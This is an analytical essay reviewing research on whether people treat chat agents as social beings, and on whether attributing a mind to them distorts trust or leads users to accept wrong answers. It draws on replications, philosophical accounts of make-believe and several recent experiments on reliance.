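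Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, give an evolutionary explanation much like Macrine's, in which the brain came to treat anything that behaves socially as a person long before machines could behave that way. They argue that everybody does this, including experts, even while believing it to be unreasonable. People can stop themselves, but the effort is hard to keep up, especially when they are tired. Somebody watching a frightening film can repeat "it's only a movie", but will then have trouble following the plot.

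If the reaction is as old and automatic as this, thirty years of computers should not have removed it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name of Nass's theory.) The results were quite different:

| | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
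|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 10 people per group | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar, 74 and 58 people | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to rule out a difference close to that size, though one of up to about 0.3 standard deviations would still fit her data. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* also lists a failed 2020 replication that used robots.

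Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and had probably never used one that commented on its own performance. She also mentions the possibility that people used to cloud storage assumed the two computers were connected and were polite on both. Both her averages are close to the original "polite" score, which fits this explanation, but Dutch participants in 2022 may use a rating scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s.

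Her result is strong evidence against the claim that everyone automatically treats every computer as a person. It is weaker evidence about chat agents, because the desktop program avoided the word "I" and language that suggested emotions, whereas chat agents use both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's finding but predicts that social reactions to language models will continue, because the technology is still emerging and gives much stronger cues. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, a human conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than before. The smaller effects are consistent with a gradual decline in social reactions, although replications often find smaller effects for other reasons.

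Habits can also be recent. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people who use such systems often develop separate scripts for them. A user may learn that "sorry, I meant the other file" gets a good result, and then type it without thinking about people. Lombard and Xu (2021) propose combining the two explanations, so that some social reactions to machines come from mindless habit and others from anthropomorphism.

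### Playing along

A child who serves a mud pie in a pretend kitchen does not eat it, because she still believes it is mud. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, who worked on one of the experiments in a foggy virtual forest, argues that much religious belief is more like the child's pretence than like her belief about the mud. He calls this attitude religious credence.

On his account, factual beliefs guide people in every setting, even while they are pretending. People lose these beliefs when they meet strong contrary evidence, whether they want to or not. Religious credences guide people mainly in certain settings, such as a service or a festival, and contrary evidence affects them less. Unlike a child's game, they help define the believer's group, and the believer feels obliged to act on them. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has described American evangelicals who pour a cup of coffee for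 God and sit down to talk, though presumably few of them expect God to drink it.

Another philosopher, Neil Levy, objects that people can also fail to use factual beliefs when those beliefs are hard to think with. A physicist knows things about solid objects that she does not use when setting a table. The errors in the story experiments could have the same cause, since it is hard to follow a plot whose main character is everywhere. People who lose track of a difficult idea are not necessarily pretending, so the errors do not show that belief in God is a credence.

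If friendly conversation with a chat agent is a game of make-believe, users can play it while believing that the agent is just software. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe such conversations as make-believe in which the user gives the agent a life of its own, and ask what people imagine it doing when they are away. Tom Roberts developed the idea in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026. That paper is a philosophical argument and involved no experiment, although Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reports it as a study showing why chatbots are popular. Roberts compares chatbots with characters in novels and films, but users help to make up a chatbot's character as they talk to it, and the character also discusses the real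 world, including the news and the weather.

The main evidence for this view is that users stop playing when they close the program. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is lonely. This is plausible for most users, but some protested bitterly when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025. Their protests do not refute Roberts, since readers also protested when Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes. But if both indifference and grief fit the theory, neither tests it well. Indifference would also fit a mindless habit, because somebody who says "thank you" automatically has no reason to worry about the machine later.

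Make-believe describes at least some users well. DOCTOR's first users were told to pretend, and many people now ask chat agents to play a part. It is less clear how people can learn facts from a game. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning but does have meaning within the make-believe, and that users can still learn from it, much as scientists learn from their instruments. On this view, a user can talk to the agent as a colleague and check its answers as she would a thermometer reading.

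People may not keep these two attitudes apart, because they can start out knowingly pretending and later forget that they are pretending. Roberts himself warns that a friendly character may persuade users of false claims. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that treating the conversation as interactive fiction does not remove the risks of emotional dependence and delusion.

### A developer says sorry

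Suppose the developer with the coding assistant complains that its code does not work. After the assistant rewrites the code, she notices she had sent it the wrong file. She types, "Sorry, that was my fault. Your first version was fine." If a colleague asked, she would say that a program cannot be offended.

Part of her message has a practical use. *Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* notes that an apology acknowledges a mistake and commits the speaker to doing better. Her acknowledgement tells the assistant to go back to the first version. An apology would be more revealing if she made it just before deleting the conversation, when the assistant could do nothing with the information. It would also be more revealing if she softened a criticism that the assistant needed in clear terms.

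If she holds two ideas of the assistant at once, the conversation has made her think of a person, and her colleague's question would make her think of a program. Soon after thinking about how the assistant works, she would probably apologize less. A label saying "this is an AI" might help a little by reminding her that it is a program, but it resembles the instruction to think of God as radically different from a human, which made no difference. The description of the invented beings worked much better, perhaps because it specified exactly what those beings could do. A note beside the code saying "the assistant has not run this" would similarly give her a fact to use when deciding whether to accept the code.

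If she is acting from habit, she says "sorry" to the assistant as she might to a stranger she has bumped into, before thinking about what it is. She would probably do so more often when tired or concentrating on something else. The label then gives her no new information. To change her behavior, it would have to interrupt her, and she might soon learn to click it away. Even if it kept her thinking of the assistant as a machine, this would take attention she needs for the code. But an apology made from habit is no reason to think she also trusts the assistant's work too much.

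If she is playing along, she is apologizing to a character and knows it. Charging her a dollar for each polite message should distinguish this explanation from the other two. Somebody who was pretending could stop at once, while somebody who was acting from habit, or who kept thinking of the assistant as a person, would slip now and then. The label "This is an AI" would affect her about as much as the words "a novel" on the cover of a book. She may not need it if she stops pretending when she reviews the code. The difficult case is a sentence like "I've checked this carefully", which could be a line that suits a conscientious character or a report of tests that the assistant ran. A label that distinguished the two would give her new information.

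None of the experiments described here compares the three explanations in people using chat agents. The evidence for coexisting ideas is the strongest, but it comes from research on God. The theory of mindless habit has the most direct evidence about machines, but its most famous result was not reproduced in a larger replication. The make-believe explanation is supported by arguments and examples but has no experiment of its own. All three could also apply to the same person, who might start by playing along, continue out of habit, and occasionally find herself wondering whether the assistant minded.

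A label identifying a conversational AI is more useful to someone who does not already know what she is talking to, such as a customer who cannot tell whether people staff an online helpdesk. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that participants directed more social signals at an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. So beliefs about the other party can affect how people react, contrary to the strongest version of the theory that these reactions are habitual. But as *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out, disclosing that a source is an AI leaves its social cues in place. The helpdesk customer will read the label once, but every reply after that will still sound human.

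## Does attributing a mind distort trust?

According to premise 4, attributing a mind to a chat agent raises users' trust in it regardless of its accuracy. The evidence supports only part of this. People who think an agent is intelligent take more of its advice, but people who think it has feelings do not, and may take slightly less. In the two largest experiments on humanlike design, users did not trust a chatbot more overall when it seemed more human.

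### What calibrated trust is

John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers who study how people work with machines, gave the standard account of calibrated trust in 2004. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

Trust can be about right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and a user trusts both about equally. Lee and See would say her trust has low resolution, because it changes little even when ability differs a lot. They also ask how specific trust is. A user with specific trust might rely on an agent for grammar but not for legal citations, and become more careful after an update that introduced mistakes.

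Researchers most often measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system, on a scale from, say, 1 to 7. This is quick, but a person's answer need not match what they do. Researchers can also let people answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and count how often they switch when the two differ. The switching rate measures reliance, though it doesn't show whether people switched at the right times. For that, researchers need to know which advice was correct:

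over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose Carla and Omar each receive 100 pieces of advice that conflict with their own answers, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Carla accepts 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Omar accepts 61 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Both switch 76 times, and both might rate their trust 5 out of 7. But Carla's over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she accepts, is 20%, while Omar's is 75%. Carla would make the better overseer, but only measures that separate right advice from wrong advice show this.

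If premise 4 is true, we would expect users to accept more advice, right or wrong, from whichever of two equally accurate agents seems more like someone. They would over-rely on that agent more and under-rely on it less. This would be a shift in bias, like the difference between Anna and Ben in the earlier example about detecting agents, and users would be no better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

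### Taking ChatGPT's word on populations

Colombatto and colleagues measured both how much people said they trusted ChatGPT and whether they followed its advice. The 410 American participants rated ChatGPT far higher on intelligence than on experience. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. The labelled answers actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the accuracy of the advice.

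Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answers more often. In the researchers' statistical model, an extra ten points of attributed intelligence (out of 100) went with roughly three more percentage points of switching, for someone who attributed hardly any experience to it. The evidence for this relationship is strong, but the relationship is modest, although Colombatto and colleagues call it strong. A difference of one standard deviation in intelligence ratings (25 points) corresponds to about 8 percentage points of switching, while switching rates had a standard deviation of about 37 points, so most of the variation in switching must have had other causes.

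People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT switched slightly less. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts. Ratings of consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), which might be due to chance. However, the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. This is strong evidence against the worry that people defer to ChatGPT on factual questions because they think it is conscious.

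Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said that they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took no more of its advice than other participants did. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that belief in machine consciousness goes with greater trust, because it would not have measured how much advice people took.

### How much the advice helped

The published averages also make it possible to estimate over-reliance and under-reliance. Participants' first answers were right 62.70% of the time, the advice was right 62.48% of the time, and the two conflicted on 38.57% of the questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever they conflicted, exactly one was right. Let *x* be the percentage of all questions on which only the advice was right, and *y* the percentage on which only the participant was right. Then

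x + y = 38.57

y − x = 62.70 − 62.48 = 0.22

which gives *x* ≈ 19.2 and *y* ≈ 19.4. The advice was therefore right in 49.7% of the conflicts, so participants could have done as well by tossing a coin.

They switched in 58.30% of the conflicts, or about 22.5% of all questions, and finished with an accuracy of 63.08%. This gain of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant. It means switches from a wrong answer to a right one barely outnumbered switches from right to wrong.

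| In a conflict | Share of all questions | Share on which participants switched | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | 19.2% | 11.4% | 60% |
| The participant was right | 19.4% | 11.1% | 57% |

Over-reliance was about 57% and under-reliance was about 40%. Participants accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. These figures are approximate because they come from averages across participants.

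The participants' trust didn't match the adviser's real record, but it was consistent with the evidence they had, so it would be unfair to call them credulous. They thought the advice came from ChatGPT, which they could reasonably expect to know more about populations than they did. The quiz gave no feedback, so they couldn't find out that the advice was only as good as their own guesses. They switched in 56.9% of conflicts in the first half of the quiz and 59.6% in the second.

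Misplaced trust also had little effect on the quiz scores of participants who switched more because they thought ChatGPT was intelligent. Someone who always switched would have scored 62.48% on average, and someone who never switched 62.70%.

They would have gained with a better adviser. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time, an agent is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 41% of two-option questions, and the agent will be right in about 93% of those disagreements. A user who switches in 58% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will be about 80% accurate. A user who trusts the agent more and always switches will be 95% accurate, even though she accepts every mistake it makes. Taking more advice is therefore a sign of distorted trust only if the advice is bad enough.

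### Why the correlation may mislead

Colombatto and colleagues measured how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was, but did not try to change that belief. Someone who had often got good answers from ChatGPT might rate it as intelligent and take its advice, and past accuracy would then explain both. Someone unsure about geography might switch answers more often and also be more impressed by anything that seemed to know the answers.

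People might also have raised their ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence because they had just taken its advice. This is less likely, because about half the participants gave their ratings before the quiz, and their average (58) was almost the same as the average for those who gave them afterwards (60).

The researchers also excluded 82 people who too often failed to recall which answer ChatGPT had just given. This is normal practice, since inattentive participants add noise. But overseers who accept advice without paying much attention to it are among those an organization would worry about most, and the results provide little evidence about them.

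Participants who more often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, rated ChatGPT as more conscious but switched to its answers less on questions of fact. Perhaps people who use AI for company don't think of it as a source of facts, or perhaps they have seen it make more mistakes.

### Making a chatbot more human

An experiment can separate cause from correlation by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in how human they seem. The second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and its social manner separately, which gave four versions. In the versions with a more human presentation, the chatbot had a name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the versions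 with a more social manner, it was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither, and they wrote more messages to it. But they did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

To measure trust, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for real money. Each participant started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. If a participant sent 40 points, the chatbot received 120. The participant then finished with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, or 60 if it returned nothing. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than they had sent, and the researchers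 had told them that it was trying to maximize its own points.

The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amounts, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small, or anything larger. Overall, people did not say they trusted the humanlike version more, either. All four researchers worked at Google, which has its own chatbot, when they did the research, though they state that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

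The game measures whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, not whether they accept wrong answers. Someone can believe what an agent says about tax law without expecting it to share its winnings. The questionnaire comes closer because it covered whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, but nobody had to act on that information. The conversations were also about everyday subjects such as food, where a mistake does little harm.

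Brazilian participants said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more, whereas Japanese participants said they trusted it less when it had the more human presentation without the warmer manner. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a machine's human touches are not authentic. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers made 108 comparisons by testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. The pooled results are much more reliable than these national differences.

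### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran a similar experiment in which bad advice could be expensive. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. Some dealt with "David", who had a photograph and wrote in a friendly, chatty way. Others dealt with "bot#156", which had a picture of a computer and wrote like a machine. The rest dealt with mixtures of the two, making eight versions in all.

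The human touches made the adviser seem somewhat more human. Its writing style had the largest effect, the photograph had a slight effect, and the name had no effect. None of these touches significantly changed people's trust in the adviser, whether measured by questions about its competence or about its warmth and goodwill.

Yet the paper's summary says that anthropomorphism reduces people's perception of risk by increasing trust. This claim comes from a different analysis, which compares people by how human they said the adviser seemed, regardless of which version they saw. Those who found it more human also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. But people gave all these ratings together, just after the conversation, so someone who had enjoyed it might have given high marks for everything.

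The experiment still cannot rule out a small effect, because its human touches were weak. The most human version seemed only 0.35 standard deviations more human than the most machine-like one. If the correlation of 0.59 were entirely causal, trust in the adviser's goodwill should have risen by about 0.21 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.59). With about 157 people per version, comparing those two versions would miss an effect of that size about half the time. The expected effect on trust in the adviser's competence is smaller (0.14), so the experiment would have missed it more often.

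Among people who said they knew more about finance, seeing the adviser as humanlike was less strongly linked to trusting it. Knowledge might protect people, since an expert can judge the recommendation itself and has less need to judge the adviser. But Reani and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge, and people who think they understand investing are sometimes wrong.

### Studies that find more trust

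A good deal of older evidence supports the idea that people trust humanlike machines more. Colombatto and colleagues cite a well-known 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley. In a driving simulator, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how well it drove. They also expected it to drive more competently.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a possible reason why attributing a mind to a machine might distort trust. Nass and Moon proposed that social cues in a machine trigger the habits people use with one another. If so, people may also expect the machine to have human abilities and trust it accordingly.

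Reviews that combine many studies also tend to find a positive link. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The link was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, so it does not seem to depend on a face or a moving body. *Talking body* mentions an earlier analysis that also found a positive effect, based on about 11,000 participants and covering robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. Another analysis, *Bridging the trust gap*, found that the link between human-likeness and trust in chatbots was stronger in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in trust among Japanese participants, and is another reason to give that result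 little weight.

Recent work on search and everyday advice has found a similar pattern. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans about ChatGPT and Google. People who used both every day rated ChatGPT as more humanlike than people who used only Google daily (4.0 against 3.0 out of 5) and more trustworthy (4.3 against 3.5). They were also more inclined to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.5 against 2.7).

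In this last answer, some people said they would knowingly give up accuracy for a more human conversation, which is alarming if taken literally, but they only had to agree with a statement in a survey, not accept a false answer. Daily users were just as willing to give up accuracy for ease of use, so human-likeness was not especially tempting. People who trust ChatGPT also have more reason to use it every day, which could explain the difference between the groups.

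In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for adjusting a chatbot's personality during a conversation. The users reported that it seemed more human and that they trusted it more. But they may have trusted it more because they could control how it behaved.

The most direct support for premise 4 in this older work is an experiment published in 2016 by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, which Colombatto and colleagues also cite. When an agent made mistakes, people lowered their trust in it less if it was more humanlike. Trust that falls too slowly after mistakes is badly calibrated, because it no longer follows the agent's record. But trust can also fall too quickly. If an agent is usually right and makes one mistake, a person who keeps trusting it may be better calibrated than one who stops.

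### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure trust and human-likeness. Studies that ask people how human an agent seems, and then how much they trust it, usually find that the two go together. Studies that randomly assign people to more or less humanlike versions find this less often. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, shows the same split in a handful of studies. Four experiments in the review varied humanlike qualities and had mixed results, including several null effects. The review also includes one study of people who already used a virtual assistant, in which those who found it more human were more inclined to believe that it acted in good faith.

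It also matters whether a study measures the trust people report or the trust they act on. Colombatto and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp in which human-likeness affected stated trust more than behavior, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice. This distinction cannot explain everything, since Reani and colleagues found no effect of their designs even on stated trust.

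The tasks differ too. Someone in a self-driving car hands over control and could get hurt, while someone in a quiz about populations risks nothing. Colombatto and colleagues think that attributing feelings to an agent might matter more when people ask for advice about relationships or mental health. This seems plausible, because a friend who has felt grief may give better advice about it than one who has only read about it, and people could apply the same reasoning to a chat agent. The results of a geography quiz therefore may not apply to someone in distress.

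The explanation that fits the most results is that humanlike design raises trust when it makes an agent seem more *competent*. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested several traits separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They had 115 people, many of them students, chat with a Google language model instructed to show a low, medium or high level of two traits at a time. For one group the traits were warmth and competence. For the other they were cognitive empathy (working out what somebody thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The table shows how much people's ratings rose on seven-point scales when a trait went from its lowest level to its highest.

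| Trait | Seems human | Trust | Seems competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change | No significant change |

People trusted the chatbot more whenever it seemed more competent. Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human but not more competent, and trust did not change. People also found the chatbot more human when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but trusted it about equally.

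In this experiment, the effect of warmth is the best support for premise 4. Friendliness does not make an answer more accurate, yet people trusted a friendly chatbot somewhat more, perhaps because it also seemed slightly more competent. If so, they were misled by its friendliness, but only a little, since competence affected trust nearly four times as much. Their reaction to competence may have been reasonable, because the chatbot may have given worse answers when told to be less competent.

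One reason for caution is that each participant talked to nine versions of the chatbot in a row and rated it after every two exchanges, which made the differences between versions much more obvious than they would be to an ordinary user. Kadambi and colleagues also measured only what people said about trust, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

Other results fit the same explanation. In the six-country experiment, people found the humanlike chatbot no more competent than the plain one and trusted it no more, whereas the car with a name and a voice seemed more competent and people trusted it more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people had a robot's advice as they identified threats and decided whether to kill. Whether the robot was physically present or only virtual made no difference, but it had more influence on people who thought it was intelligent.

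In one experiment in the systematic review, however, describing an agent in human terms affected whether people took its advice, but the effect appeared only when the researchers controlled for how competent the agent seemed. So human-likeness may have its own effect that a change in apparent competence can hide.

Premise 4 should therefore be narrower. Attributing *intelligence* to a chat agent probably makes people rely on it more, but there is no good evidence that attributing feelings or consciousness does so on factual tasks. This matters for the comparison with gods and spirits, because people are most struck by the idea that a chat agent might feel something, yet that idea seems to have the least influence on whether they take its advice.

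Believing that an agent is intelligent partly means expecting it to be right often, and for many tasks in late 2026 that expectation is justified. Trust becomes distorted when people infer competence from a poor indicator, such as a friendly manner, or when they trust the agent on tasks it does badly because it does other tasks well.

None of the chatbot experiments described here tests premise 4, that this extra trust is independent of accuracy. A suitable experiment would use four versions of an agent, combining a humanlike or plain style with advice that is right 60% or 90% of the time. Participants would learn after each question whether the advice had been right, so they could adjust. The researchers would count how often people accepted wrong advice. If premise 4 is true, people would accept more wrong advice from the humanlike agent even after many rounds of feedback. If style affects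 only first impressions, the difference between the two styles would disappear as people learned how accurate each agent was.

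## Does it make users miss errors?

Premise 5 is that misplaced trust makes users miss errors. The link between trust and error has some support, since people who trust AI more accept more of its wrong answers. There is much less evidence that attributing a mind to the agent causes the problem. In the most direct test, a video led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models but hardly changed how often they accepted a model's answers. A warm manner may lead people to accept more wrong answers, but it seems to make them accept more right ones too.

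### Catching errors and doubting everything

Freire and colleagues warn that anthropomorphism can act as a cognitive illusion that biases how users interpret a system's output. This might reduce users' sensitivity, making them worse at telling right output from wrong, or shift their response bias, making them readier to accept anything they read. The same distinction applies to detecting agents.

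Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. After a colleague reminds her that the agent is only a machine, she becomes more skeptical of everything and accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She rejects two more of the ten wrong answers, but also 18 more of the 90 right ones. This may be a good trade if she checks the answers she rejects, but not if she discards them. If the colleague had instead explained what the agent's mistakes usually look like, she might have caught the same two errors without rejecting any more right answers. Both pieces of advice would look equally good in a study that counted only accepted errors.

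Most experiments also record only people's final answers, so someone who notices that the AI's answer looks odd but accepts it anyway gets the same score as someone who noticed nothing.

### Three videos about language models

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing what people believe about language models changes how they behave. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One explained the mechanism that produces a model's text, one described the tasks that models are good for, and one presented models as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

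In their first study, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then used a seven-point scale to rate the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Capacities | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

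The "emotional" group of capacities included having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware, as well as feelings. Some participants may simply have repeated what the companion video implied, but its effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned. People who watched the machine or tool video did not give lower ratings than people who watched no video.

Attributing more of a mind to language models did not lead to more trust in their output. Viewers of the companion video reported the least trust (4.31 out of 7), and viewers of the tool video reported the most (4.77).

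The second study, nine months later, tested reliance. 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, and answered eight hard questions with two options each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. With each question they saw an answer of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained contradictions.

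The companion video again led people to attribute greater capacities to language models, but none of the videos significantly changed overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video.

A small effect is still possible. Participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities did not predict agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern with advice about populations. In Chen's data, each extra point on the cognitive capacity rating went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing, and the companion video raised those ratings by roughly half a point. If the whole correlation were causal, the video should have raised agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. The companion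 group agreed about 1.5 points more often than the others, but a difference that small could easily be chance in a study of this size. Using a companion app for months might change people's beliefs much more than a short video does, and nobody in this study had done that.

### Contradictions and errors

The machine video did change how people treated answers that contradicted themselves.

| | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with self-contradictory answers |
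|---|---|---|
| Average over all groups | 85% | 62% |
| Viewers of the machine video | 87% | 57% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help users stay vigilant and detect unreliable output. The result supports the suggestion about vigilance but does not show that these viewers caught more errors.

A reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing anything about the subject, but a wrong answer may be perfectly consistent. For example, one of Theta's wrong answers stated that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, and that echidnas do not. Echidnas do lay eggs, but a reader could not tell that from the answer. One of Theta's right answers named echidnas as egg-layers, but then contradicted itself by adding that perhaps all mammals give birth to live young.

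Because Theta's right and wrong answers contradicted themselves equally often, participants gained nothing by rejecting the contradictory ones. They chose the right option 45% of the time whether Theta's answer was consistent or not. They spent longer on contradictory answers (77 seconds on average, against 57 for consistent ones), so many probably noticed a problem, but they had no way to tell which half of the contradiction was true.

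Participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and only 71% of its right ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .056), and it probably arose from the choice of questions, because several of the true answers are surprising. For example, the human brain is smaller than it was 100,000 years ago, but a reader who assumes it has grown will find the wrong answer more plausible. Overseers face the same difficulty when they judge an agent's work by whether it sounds right.

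Contradictions are probably a better warning in ordinary use than they were in this experiment. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and contradicts itself in 40% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Among 100 answers, 4 wrong ones and about 4.5 right ones will contain a contradiction, so a contradictory answer has a 47% chance of being wrong. A user who checks every contradictory answer will find four errors in eight or nine checks, compared with about one if she checked the same number at random. She will miss the other six errors if she looks only for contradictions.

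The machine video also made people warier of contradictions without reducing the capacities they attributed to language models, so its effect cannot have come from people seeing less of a mind in the models. Perhaps learning how a model produces text made it easier for viewers to believe that it would contradict itself.

### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's manner while keeping its facts the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answers, which were wrong half the time. The chatbot answered one group neutrally, while for the other it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded which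 pages they visited.

| The chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth on the odds of agreeing | p |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Multiplied by about 2.1 | .030 |
| Right | Multiplied by about 1.9 | .057 |

Yazan and colleagues stress the result for wrong answers because only that one reached statistical significance. They conclude that warmth nudges users towards agreement particularly when the chatbot is misleading them. But the effects for right and wrong answers are almost the same size, with p-values on either side of .05. When the researchers analyzed all the answers together, the effect of warmth was not significant (p = .077). If warmth had any effect, it probably biased people towards agreeing with the chatbot in general rather than changing their ability to spot errors.

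Warmth did not significantly reduce users' accuracy, even on questions where the chatbot was wrong. This is less surprising because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The warm manner didn't stop people from checking either. Whether they checked depended much more on the person than on the chatbot or the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who generally trusted chatbots checked elsewhere less and agreed with the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong. This fits what premise 5 implies about trust, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot could have affected it.

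Checking did not reliably help, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had looked for questions on which sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. Dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and various sources wrongly put elephants first, so a user who distrusted the chatbot and looked the answer up could still get it wrong.

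### Following faulty advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, on how readily people follow an AI's wrong answers. The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

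Participants with an AI assistant could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each answer. In the first experiment, 359 people worked either with the assistant or without it.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gave the right answer if asked | 71.0% |
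| Assistant gave the wrong answer if asked | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant also raised their confidence by about 12 points out of 100, although half of its answers were wrong.

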